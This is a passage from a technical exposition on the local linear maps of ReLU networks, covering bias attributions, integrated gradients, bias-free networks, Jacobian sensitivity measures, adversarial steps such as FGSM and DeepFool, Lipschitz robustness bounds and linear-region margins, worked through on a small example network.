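They call the separate products in ∇_b f·b bias-gradients, and these and the input gradient make up the full gradient. At (2, 1) it consists of (5, −4) for the inputs and (0, 0, −2, 0, 0.5) for the biases. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove that the identity holds for any locally affine layer and still holds when layers are composed or their outputs are added. It therefore holds for convolutional networks with skip connections, but several transformer components break it.

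The list b must include more than the parameters that software labels as biases, or the sum will not equal the output. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode also adds a constant, β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). With γ = 1, μ = 3, √(σ² + ε) = 2 and β = 0.5, the layer computes z/2 − 1, so its bias is −1 even though β is positive. Srinivas and Fleuret call contributions like the one from μ implicit biases, and report that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

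The total c depends only on the function near x, but how much each bias contributes to it depends on how the network computes that function. For example, ReLU(x) − 1 and ReLU(x − 1) both equal x − 1 when x > 1, so they have the same slope, 1, and the same constant, −1. The −1 comes from the output bias in the first network and from the hidden unit's bias in the second.

### Why one score per input is not enough

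Most explanation methods give each input coordinate one score and give none to the constant term c. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that such a saliency map cannot, in general, have both of two desirable properties. The first is completeness, which means that some fixed rule recovers f(x) from the map and x. The usual rule is to add up the scores, but they allow any rule, so the gradient is complete for networks without biases, where its dot product with x equals the output. The second is weak dependence, which means that the map stays the same throughout a linear region and depends only on the affine function there. The gradient always has this second property.

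No map with one score per input can have both properties in general. On one region of a network with d inputs, the affine function w·x + c has d + 1 free numbers and the map has only d, so two different affine functions must share a map. Completeness would then require the rule to return both w·x + c and w′·x + c′ from the same map and the same x. That is impossible, because two different affine functions cannot agree at every point of the region. In the example, raising the output bias from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the output at (2, 1) from 4.5 to 5.5 but does not change the gradient, (5, −4), so no rule could recover both outputs from the gradient.

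The counting step relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with w and c. Without it, one could encode c in the decimal digits of w without losing any information. Such a map would be too hard to read to be useful, so the missing assumption hardly matters in practice.

Measuring the output relative to a baseline input x₀ does not generally help, because the rule must then recover f(x) − f(x₀), and the constant terms of the local maps at x and x₀ may not cancel. They cancel when x and x₀ lie in the same region, and both are zero when the network has no biases.

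Keeping both J and c satisfies both conditions, and so does the full gradient, which can also be drawn. A convolutional layer applies one bias at every position of the image, so the bias-gradients form a picture. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these pictures and of gradient × input, rescales each to between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. The sum again has one score per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

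They blacked out the pixels that each method rated least important, and the output of an ImageNet classifier changed least when FullGrad chose the pixels. Grabska-Barwińska doubts that the biases explain this result. She found that, in every layer of the classifier VGG-16, maps made from the units' values identified the important pixels more accurately than maps made from the biases. Adding up the value maps from only the top three layers also gave better results than her version of FullGrad. She concludes that FullGrad works because it combines layers, and that accounting exactly for the output matters little.

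### Saturation and integrated gradients

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat after that, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so gradient × input is 0 and the constant supplies the whole output. The full gradient assigns 1 to the output bias and 0 to the bias inside the ReLU, because that ReLU is off. Many people find it odd that x gets no credit, since the output would be 0 if x were 0.

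Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, gives x that credit. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies by the distance moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

From a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in output. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) for the networks considered here. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at points along the line, although a piecewise linear network allows an exact calculation.

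Being complete relative to a baseline, integrated gradients cannot in general stay constant within a region. Consider

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1).

When both inputs are below 1, the function equals x₁ + 3x₂. When both are above 1, it equals 3x₁ + x₂, because the constants −2 and +2 cancel. The attributions below use a baseline of (0, 0).

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Output |
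|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | 16 |

All three inputs lie in one region and have the same gradient, but integrated gradients ranks x₂ first for the first input, ties x₁ and x₂ for the second, and ranks x₁ first for the third. Each path starts in the region where x₂ has the larger slope, and the share of the path in that region shrinks as the input moves outwards. Here the biases add nothing to the local constant, but they place the kinks at 1 and so determine the attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret give the same attributions for a function that drops to 0 when one of x₁ and x₂ is above 1 and the other is not. That function is discontinuous, so no ReLU network can compute it, but the continuous version here has the same gradients along all three paths.

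They call the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counter-intuitive, because the output there is more sensitive to x₁. This objection is fair if the scores are meant to show sensitivity. But (2.5, 3.5) correctly accounts for the output's rise from 0 to 6, given the chosen baseline and path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices like these, and that studies should report them with the scores.

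Choosing a reference point x̃ where the output is zero also removes the constant. If x̃ lies in the same region as x, then f(x) = J(x − x̃) exactly. In the example, (1.1, 1) and (0.7, 0.5) both have output 0 and share a region with (2, 1). The contributions of the two inputs are (4.5, 0) with the first reference point and (6.5, −2) with the second. Both pairs sum to 4.5, so the local map gives no reason to prefer either reference point.

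Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory behind a widely used family of saliency methods, chooses reference points of this kind layer by layer. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that the points must lie in the same linear region as the input, and find that many points in a small network lie outside it. The method reduces to a form of gradient × input if the points do not change with the layer's input, but if they may change, a user can choose them to justify any explanation.

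### How much the effective bias matters in trained networks

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on c. They computed the local map at each test image and classified it using only Jx or only c. They also trained the same kind of network without biases. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

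| Dataset | Trained with biases | Jx only | c only | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% | 94.1% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so using the same constant for every image would give 10% accuracy. The effective bias c reaches 62.2% accuracy because it changes with the activation pattern, which depends on the image. A saliency map that leaves out c can therefore omit much of what the network has detected. But a network trained without biases loses only about four points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the weights can do most of what c does there.

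Wang and colleagues also developed bias backpropagation, which divides c among the input pixels. Starting at the last layer, it divides each unit's bias among the units in the layer below, adds those units' own biases, and repeats this down to the input. The resulting pixel scores add up to c. Many sharing rules are possible, and they offer three. In one, a negative bias goes mainly to the inputs that raised the unit's sum most. Those shares depend on x, so the scores can change within a region even though c does not.

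Deleting the biases from a trained network is a different experiment, because it also changes the activation patterns. Grabska-Barwińska did this to more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Of the six without batch normalisation, five lost less than 1% in accuracy. Their outputs were close to the originals multiplied by a number below 1, so the networks mostly chose the same classes with less confidence. The classifiers with batch normalisation stopped working, which fits the report that implicit biases are often large. But when she gradually shrank the biases of ResNet-50 to zero while retraining it, the network recovered more than 99% of its performance. Gradient × input then added up exactly to the class score, but the best saliency maps she could extract were no better than before.

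### Networks without biases

Removing the biases makes every region a cone. Multiplying an input x by a positive number k then multiplies every weighted sum by k, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the same entry stays largest in each pooling window. A region that contains x therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through x. With two input variables, the regions are wedges that meet at the origin.

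In a ReLU network without biases, the straight line from zero to x stays inside one cone, where the gradient is constant, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use this to compute integrated gradients with one gradient evaluation instead of the 20 to 300 usually needed to approximate it. They trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. The two attributions differed by 79% to 98% on average in the networks with biases and by at most 1.2% in those without, where the remaining difference came from approximating the integral. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest scores, from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50.

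The speed-up matters most when attributions are part of training, for example to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with a standard sampling method, using 32 reference inputs, as with their own method. On a small medical dataset, the sampling method performed slightly better than theirs once it used more than 32 reference inputs.

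Homogeneity also determines how a network responds to contrast. Image classifiers usually receive pixel values with the average subtracted, so multiplying the input by 0.3 fades the picture towards grey. Without biases, all the logits shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. Hesse and colleagues confirmed that fading the images left the accuracy of a bias-free AlexNet unchanged, while the ordinary version lost accuracy sharply. But the probabilities do change. Two logits of 2 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 73%, and tripling the contrast raises this to 95%. The leading class's probability rises with contrast whether or not the picture is easier to recognise.

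This forced scaling helps networks remove noise from photographs. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019) wrote a denoiser's output as Jy + c for a noisy image y and tracked the size of c. It stayed small at the noise levels used in training and grew sharply above them, where the denoiser also began to fail. They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, from four different architectures. A bias-free network trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still matched the best denoisers at a standard deviation of 90.

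Scaling suggests why bias-free networks can handle more noise than they were trained on. Dividing an image with noise of 90 by 9 gives a faint image with noise of 10, which is within the training range, and a bias-free network must produce the same output for both, apart from the factor of 9. That does not guarantee good results on faint images, but Mohan and colleagues found the same pattern in all four architectures. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free approach throughout a more modern convolutional network.

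Arcadia Science uses bias-free networks to estimate the effects of genes. In simulated data, averaging the network's Jacobian over the test examples recovered the true additive effect of each gene variant.

Removing the biases rules out some functions. A bias-free network must output zero when its input is zero. With a single input, it can compute only functions made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin, so it cannot represent even ReLU(x − 1). Any task that depends on an absolute threshold, such as whether a temperature is above 38 degrees, has the same difficulty unless another input supplies a fixed scale. Adding an input that always equals 1 solves the problem, but the weights on that input then act as biases. Hesse and colleagues point out that a zero baseline gives little credit to features whose values are near zero, even when those values are informative. They recommend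 checking whether each model can do without biases before relying on the simpler attributions.

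## Sensitivity measures read from the local map

An image classifier's Jacobian J has too many entries to inspect individually, so users have to reduce it to a few numbers or a direction. The right reduction depends on which input changes matter, since different norms of J measure sensitivity to random noise and to deliberate attacks. Each measure below is exact for changes that stay inside the linear region and an estimate for changes that leave it.

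### One derivative, random noise and the worst direction

A single entry of J, ∂f_k/∂x_i, such as the 5 for x₁ at (2, 1), measures how f_k responds to x_i alone, but its size depends on the units of x_i. If x₁ were a length in metres, measuring it in centimetres would reduce the 5 to 0.05. Comparing derivatives across inputs, or combining them in a norm, therefore makes sense only if the inputs share a scale, as pixels do.

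The Frobenius norm combines all the entries:

‖J‖_F = √(Σ J_ki²).

It measures the average response to random noise, as Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. Suppose each input receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance ε. Output k then changes by Σᵢ J_ki δᵢ. When we square this and average over the noise, the cross terms vanish because the noise in different inputs is independent, which leaves ε Σᵢ J_ki². Adding up the outputs gives

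E‖Jδ‖₂² = ε‖J‖_F².

The example has only one output, so we treat the pooled values p₁ and p₂ as outputs here. At (2, 1) their Jacobian has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and its Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.16. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input therefore moves the pair (p₁, p₂) by a root-mean-square distance of 0.316, provided the noisy input stays inside the region.

The largest singular value gives the worst case instead of the average:

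σ_max(J) = max ‖Jv‖₂ over all v with ‖v‖₂ = 1.

The vector v that attains the maximum, called the top right singular vector, is the direction in which a small step changes the outputs most. For the pooled values it is (1, −1)/√2, and a step in that direction moves them by 3 per unit of length, compared with 1 for a step along (1, 1)/√2. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm, here 9 + 1 = 10.

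For a single output, both norms equal the length of the gradient, √41 or 6.40 in the example, but one measures the effect of a worst-case step and the other the typical effect of random noise. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d inputs has a typical length of s√d but changes the output by only about s times the gradient's length. A worst-case step as long as the noise therefore has √d times the effect. With 150,000 inputs, this factor is nearly 400, which is why a classifier can be unaffected by heavy noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

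Power iteration finds σ_max without writing out J. It multiplies a starting vector by J in a forward pass with the switches frozen, then by Jᵀ in a backward pass, rescales the result and repeats. For the pooled values, the vector (1, 0) becomes (5, −4) and then (41, −40), which is already close to the direction (1, −1). *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses the same procedure on single layers whose matrices are too large to store.

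Another measure of sensitivity, used in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), is the volume of a box enclosing all the outputs that can be reached when every input varies by up to ε. If both inputs of the example vary by up to 0.1 around (2, 1), p₁ and p₂ each range over an interval of length 0.6, so the box has area 0.36. This overstates the area of the reachable set, which is a parallelogram of area 0.12. Volume can also understate sensitivity, because it is close to zero if one output barely responds, even if another varies widely.

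### The worst change under other limits

The direction that changes an output most depends on how we limit the size of the change. For one output with gradient g, the largest rise that a change of size ε can produce is

max g·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which equals ε‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm of the norm that limits δ. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l∞ are each other's. The table applies this to the gradient (5, −4) with ε = 0.1.

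| Norm limiting the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Best step | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 norm, 6.40 | (0.078, −0.062) | 0.64 |
| l∞ | l1 norm, 9 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| l1 | l∞ norm, 5 | (0.1, 0) | 0.5 |

Under an l2 limit, the best step follows the gradient. Under an l1 limit, it puts the whole change into the most sensitive input. An l∞ limit applies to each input separately, so the best step moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign.

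This last step is the basis of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 along with a linear explanation of adversarial examples. It raises the classifier's training loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

Suppose the example network assigns an input to class A when f is positive and to class B otherwise. For an input in class A, the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−f)), has gradient −∇f/(1 + e^f). At (2, 1) the denominator is about 91, so the gradient is small, but taking the sign discards its size. With ε = 0.1 the step is (−0.1, 0.1), and the output falls from 4.5 to 3.6. For two classes, no other l∞ step of this size lowers f more inside the region. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of all the logits, and another direction may reach a particular wrong class sooner.

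### Jacobian norms and generalisation

Novak and colleagues asked why large networks often perform better on new data than small ones, although they have more capacity to overfit. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the width, depth, activation function, optimiser and other settings. For most comparisons they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly. They averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over test images and compared this average with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

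A lower norm was associated with a smaller gap on all four datasets. The team also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect, such as whether they were trained on true or random labels, used ReLU or a saturating activation, or used small batches or the full dataset at each training step. In each comparison, the choice that improved generalisation also lowered the norm. The number of linear regions that a path through input space crosses was a less useful measure because it depends heavily on the number of units.

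The norm also varied across input space. On an MNIST network, it dropped sharply near training images and stayed roughly uniform along random ellipses. An average over random inputs would therefore be a poor measure of sensitivity on real images.

Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, which predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits. The size of this Jacobian depends on the network's confidence as well as on how strongly the logits respond to the input. In the example, let the probability of class A be p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), whose gradient is p(1 − p)∇f. At (2, 1), the logit gradient has length 6.40, but p is 0.989, so the probability gradient has length 0.07. At (1, 1.05), where f is −0.5 and the logit gradient is (3, 0), the probability gradient has length 0.71. By their measure, the network is about ten times as sensitive at the second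 input, although the logit gradient there is less than half as long.

Confident mistakes have the same effect. Among individual test images, the highest norms belonged mostly to misclassified ones, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. The study covers only fully connected image classifiers, and a correlation across networks does not show that lowering the norm improves generalisation.

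Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, suspected that neither the Jacobian nor second derivatives could fully describe robustness to adversarial changes. He proposed measuring how the derivative of f with respect to the parameters θ changes as the input x moves, which is given by the matrix of mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂θ∂x. In the example at (2, 1), the derivative of f with respect to the output weight on p₁ is p₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, so its mixed derivatives are 2 and −1. In experiments on CIFAR-10, even simple upper bounds on this measure correlated with the generalisation gap. This supports the measure as another predictor of generalisation, but does not settle whether the Jacobian misses something important about adversarial changes.

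### Estimating the distance to a decision boundary

A large gradient matters less if the output is far from changing the decision. For a network that decides by the sign of f, dividing the output by the length of the gradient combines the two:

estimated distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

The estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ is the exact l2 distance from x to the surface where the local affine map equals zero. The shortest step to that surface is −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂². If the change in the input is measured in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces the l2 norm of the gradient in the estimate. A classifier with several logits needs one estimate for each rival class, computed from the difference between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, and the difference between their gradients. The smallest of these is the estimate for the classifier.

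In the example, the estimated distance from (2, 1) to the decision boundary is 4.5/√41 = 0.703. The corresponding step leads to (1.451, 1.439), where the local map of the starting region predicts an output of 0, but the true output is 0.854. Along the way, unit 1 overtakes unit 2 in their pooling window, and the gradient changes from (5, −4) to (3, 0). The output falls more slowly after this switch, so the estimate is too short. The true distance is 0.837, and the nearest boundary point is (1.167, 1.083), where the boundary bends.

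From (1, 1.05) the error goes the other way. The output is −0.5 and the gradient is (3, 0), so the estimated distance to zero output is 0.167. But a short step towards larger x₁ and smaller x₂ makes unit 2 the winner, which changes the gradient to (5, −4). The output then rises faster and reaches zero at a distance of 0.109 from the starting point. Using 0.167 as a safety margin would overstate it by half.

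The estimate can also fail completely. At (−2, −3) all four units are off, so the output is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The estimated distance is infinite, but the decision boundary is 1.12 away.

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, takes the estimated step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the decision changes. In practice it makes each step slightly longer so that the input crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. Starting from (2, 1) and without this extra length, the second step is 0.854/3 = 0.285 along x₁ and reaches the boundary. The total change has length 0.942, which includes movement from the first step in a direction that has no effect under the later gradient. Starting from (1, 1.05), the first step already changes the decision, so DeepFool stops with a change of length 0.167.

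Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, but a smaller change might also work. Croce and colleagues look for smaller changes by finding the nearest point of the decision boundary within one linear region at a time. From (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is 0.837 away and lies in the starting region. From (1, 1.05), the nearest boundary point in the starting region is 0.170 away, but the neighbouring region contains one 0.109 away, which is the true distance.

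Solving the problem in every region would give the exact distance, but large networks have far too many regions. Croce and colleagues therefore search 400 or 500 of them, sampling points near the best solution so far. In most cases, their attack did at least as well as the best of three established attacks, including DeepFool. For some networks trained to resist attack, it found much smaller l2 changes, so those networks were less robust than they had appeared under the established attacks.

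### From one gradient to a guarantee

Guaranteeing a minimum distance from x to any point where f = 0 requires a limit on how steep the network can be anywhere near x. The local Lipschitz constant L is such a limit, so the outputs at any two points y and z in this neighbourhood differ by at most L‖y − z‖. Reaching f = 0 from x therefore requires a change of at least |f(x)|/L, provided that L holds over a ball around x with at least that radius.

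In a piecewise affine network, the Lipschitz constant L over a ball is the largest gradient norm among the regions that the ball meets. Avant and Morgansen prove the corresponding result for the whole input space by following the straight line between two points. In each region the line crosses, the output changes by at most the length of that piece of the line times the region's gradient norm, so the total change is at most the line's full length times the largest of these norms. A short step along the gradient in the region with the largest gradient norm attains this bound. For several outputs, the norm of the Jacobian J replaces the gradient norm.

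The gradient norm at x is therefore only a lower bound on L, so the one-step estimate is at least the guaranteed distance |f(x)|/L. The true distance is also at least |f(x)|/L. These bounds don't determine which of the two is larger, so the estimate can be too large or too small.

In the example, the steepest gradient in any region is (5, −4), so L = √41 in every neighbourhood that meets a region with this gradient. At (2, 1) the one-step estimate already uses this gradient, so the estimate of 0.703 is also a guaranteed distance. At (1, 1.05) the guaranteed distance is 0.5/√41 = 0.078, less than half the estimate.

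Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the result to general norms and to points on region boundaries, where the gradient does not exist. There they use the generalised Jacobian, which contains the limits of nearby Jacobians and all weighted averages of those limits. They also warn against relying on the largest gradient reported by automatic differentiation, which can return too steep a slope where kinks cancel. They prove that this kind of error occurs only for a set of weights with zero volume.

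Sampling many points in the neighbourhood and keeping the largest gradient norm still gives only a lower bound on L. CLEVER estimates the maximum by fitting a statistical model of extreme values to such samples. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) classes CLEVER's result as an estimate without a formal guarantee, because a small steep region may contain none of the samples.

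### Bounds from the layers

The simplest guaranteed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices. ReLU and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows each contribute a factor of 1, because neither increases the distance between two inputs. In the example, the largest singular values are 3.09 for W₁ and 2.24 for W₂, so the bound is 6.91, which is 8% above the true constant of 6.40. The excess is small in this tiny network but multiplies with depth, because the bound assumes that each layer's most-stretched output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

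Avant and Morgansen tighten this bound for a particular neighbourhood. For each unit, they compute the largest weighted sum that any input in the neighbourhood could produce. If that sum is negative, the unit stays off and they delete its row. A unit that is off at the original input but could switch on gets a factor below 1, because it passes on only the part of the change after it switches on. The resulting layer bound also limits how far the layer's outputs can move, and that limit becomes the size of the neighbourhood for the next layer.

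At (2, 1), unit 4 stays off. Deleting its row reduces the first layer's norm from 3.09 to 3 and the network bound to 6.71. The table compares the resulting guarantees with the other distances calculated above.

| Method | From (2, 1) | From (1, 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the product of layer norms | 0.652 | 0.072 |
| Guaranteed by Avant and Morgansen's bound | 0.671 | 0.075 |
| Guaranteed by the exact Lipschitz constant | 0.703 | 0.078 |
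| One-step estimate | 0.703 | 0.167 |
| True distance | 0.837 | 0.109 |
| DeepFool | 0.942 | 0.167 |

When pooling windows overlap, one unit can be the maximum in several of them, and a change in that unit is then copied to each window's output. If a unit can belong to up to n windows, the pooling layer's Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is √n. With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, a unit can belong to up to four windows, so the constant is 2. Avant and Morgansen note that published work sometimes overlooks this factor, which would invalidate the claimed guarantee.

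Their method took 0.1 seconds for a small MNIST network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, for one image and one neighbourhood size on a desktop computer. The guarantees were much stronger than those from the plain product but still weak. For an image in a small CIFAR-10 network, they proved that no change shorter than 0.0042 alters the decision, which is about ten times the distance guaranteed by the plain product. The best attack they tried needed a change of length 2.6. The smallest change that alters the decision therefore has a length between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of about 600.

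### Exact calculation and relaxation

An exact calculation must account for which switches can occur together. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1 and writes both the forward pass and backpropagation as linear constraints. A mixed-integer solver, which handles both whole-number and continuous variables, then searches for the steepest gradient that some input in the neighbourhood actually produces. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation for every ReLU network in the l1 or l∞ norm.

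Relaxation avoids the search by letting an uncertain switch take any value between 0 and 1. Near (1, 1.05), the only uncertainty is whether unit 1 or unit 2 is the maximum in their window. If s is the share given to unit 2, the gradient is (3 + 2s, −4s). It is longest at s = 1, where unit 2 is the maximum, so the relaxed bound is exact here. With more uncertain switches, a relaxation may include combinations that no input can produce. In the example, unit 1 is never the maximum in its window when units 3 and 4 are both off, but a relaxation that treats the switches separately could still include that case.

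Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a tighter relaxation in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. For example, if a ReLU could be on or off and its incoming derivative during backpropagation lies between −1.5 and 1.5, earlier methods bounded the outgoing derivative by the same fixed interval. Shi and colleagues bound it by linear functions of the incoming derivative, which excludes many impossible values. If time allows, they also bound the on and off cases separately and keep the larger bound.

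On a network with 32 units per hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound was 102.64, looser than the 33.02 from multiplying layer norms. Shi and colleagues obtained a bound of 16.30 in 14 seconds. The next table shows their averages for larger networks, with l∞ as the norm for both inputs and outputs.

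| Network | Product of layer norms | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 397 | 52 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 25,096 | 137 s |

A bound can improve by a factor of several hundred and still be too loose to use. With a constant of 1.05 million, and allowing for both logits to move, a lead of 10 between the top two logits guarantees the decision only for pixel changes below about 0.000005. One step of an ordinary 8-bit image is much larger, at 0.004 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

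If bounds on ∂f/∂xᵢ show that it is positive over a whole range of xᵢ, then raising xᵢ within that range always raises the output. Shi and colleagues checked this for a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over its full range while holding the others fixed. They proved that the output rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people and with age for 40 of them. For the rest, the output may not always rise, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it does.

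### Current scale

Exact mixed-integer methods remain limited to small networks, according to the 2026 review. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds than the product of layer norms, but the computation it needs grows quickly with network size. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, found it intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs. They therefore replace the network with a smaller one that computes the same function near the chosen input, and they provide a test that can confirm when the resulting bound is exact.

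*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) splits the semidefinite problem into a sequence of smaller ones, one layer at a time, and uses the local range of each unit to tighten the bound. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula but gives a somewhat looser bound. Both give guaranteed bounds for deep feedforward networks.

Another approach is to build the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that certifying a decision takes only one forward pass when the Lipschitz constant is known. Ordinary training leaves the constant unknown, so the architecture or training method must control it from the start. It must also keep the logits far enough apart for the certified distances to be useful.

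## How far from the input the local map stays exact

The example network computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5 at (2, 1) and for some distance around it. The shape of the linear region determines that distance, which we can calculate from the values and gradients of the hidden units at (2, 1).

### A linear region as a set of inequalities

While the activation pattern stays fixed, the weighted sum z of every hidden unit is an affine function of the input, just as the output is. For any input y in the same region as x,

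z(y) = z(x) + ∇z·(y − x).

A unit that is on at x stays on while this expression is positive, and a unit that is off stays off while it is negative. Each condition is a linear inequality in y, so the linear region, where they all hold, is a convex polyhedron.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove this one layer at a time. The first layer's conditions involve only its own weights and biases. Once they hold, the second layer's sums are affine in the input, so their conditions are linear too. The same argument applies to each later hidden layer.

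A max-pooling window of N units adds N − 1 inequalities, one for each unit that the largest unit must continue to exceed. Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling or convolutions with large strides because these add none.

The region containing (2, 1) in the example satisfies these inequalities:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 (unit 1 is on)
- 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 (unit 2 is on)
- x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 2 (unit 3 is on)
- x₂ ≤ 3 (unit 4 is off)
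- x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ −1 (unit 2 is ahead of unit 1)

The second window adds no inequality, because unit 3 is on and unit 4 is off. The inequality for unit 2 is redundant, since a unit larger than a positive one must be positive. The other four inequalities enclose a quadrilateral with corners at (1/3, 2/3), (4/3, −1/3), (8, 3) and (5, 3). Its two long sides are parallel and 1.34 apart.

### The region margin

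A unit switches where its sum z reaches zero. As with the estimated distance to a decision boundary, the nearest such point is |z|/‖∇z‖₂ away, because a step δ changes z by at most ‖∇z‖₂ times its length. The nearest boundary sets the region margin, so for a network without max-pooling

margin = min |z| / ‖∇z‖₂ over all hidden units.

The distance to a pooling boundary follows in the same way. If unit j wins a window, its lead over unit k is zⱼ − zₖ, and the gradient of this lead is ∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ. The two units tie at a distance of

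|zⱼ − zₖ| / ‖∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ‖₂.

The table applies both formulas to the example at (2, 1).

| Boundary | Value at (2, 1) | Gradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 switches off | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| Unit 2 switches off | 3 | (2, −1) | 1.342 |
| Unit 3 switches off | 2 | (−1, 2) | 0.894 |
| Unit 4 switches on | −2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Unit 1 overtakes unit 2 | lead of 1 | (1, −2) | 0.447 |

Software that checks only the ReLU boundaries would give a margin of 0.894, twice the correct value of 0.447. The nearest boundary is a pooling tie at (1.8, 1.4), where units 1 and 2 both equal 2.2.

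The gradient of a unit in a deeper layer is valid only inside the current region, so the hyperplane calculated from it may be in the wrong place outside that region. The minimum distance from the input to a hyperplane is still correct, because no unit switches before the moving input reaches the nearest hyperplane.

For changes measured in another norm, the dual norm of the gradient replaces its l2 norm. Lee and colleagues credit this result to concurrent work by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein. At (2, 1), the l∞ margin is 1/3 and the l1 margin is 1/2.

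Most of the computation goes into finding the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues send one vector per input coordinate through the frozen network, as when building J column by column, plus a zero vector whose results they subtract to remove the effect of the biases. Each pass covers all the hidden units, so a network with D inputs needs only D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. Backpropagation needs a separate pass for each hidden unit. When they trained on MNIST using these gradients, each step was about 12 times faster than with backpropagation.

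Finding an upper bound on the margin takes much less computation than finding the margin itself. Because the margin is a minimum over units, |z|/‖∇z‖₂ for any single unit is an upper bound on it. A few backward passes may therefore be enough to show that a margin is too small for some purpose, but showing that it is large enough requires checking every unit.

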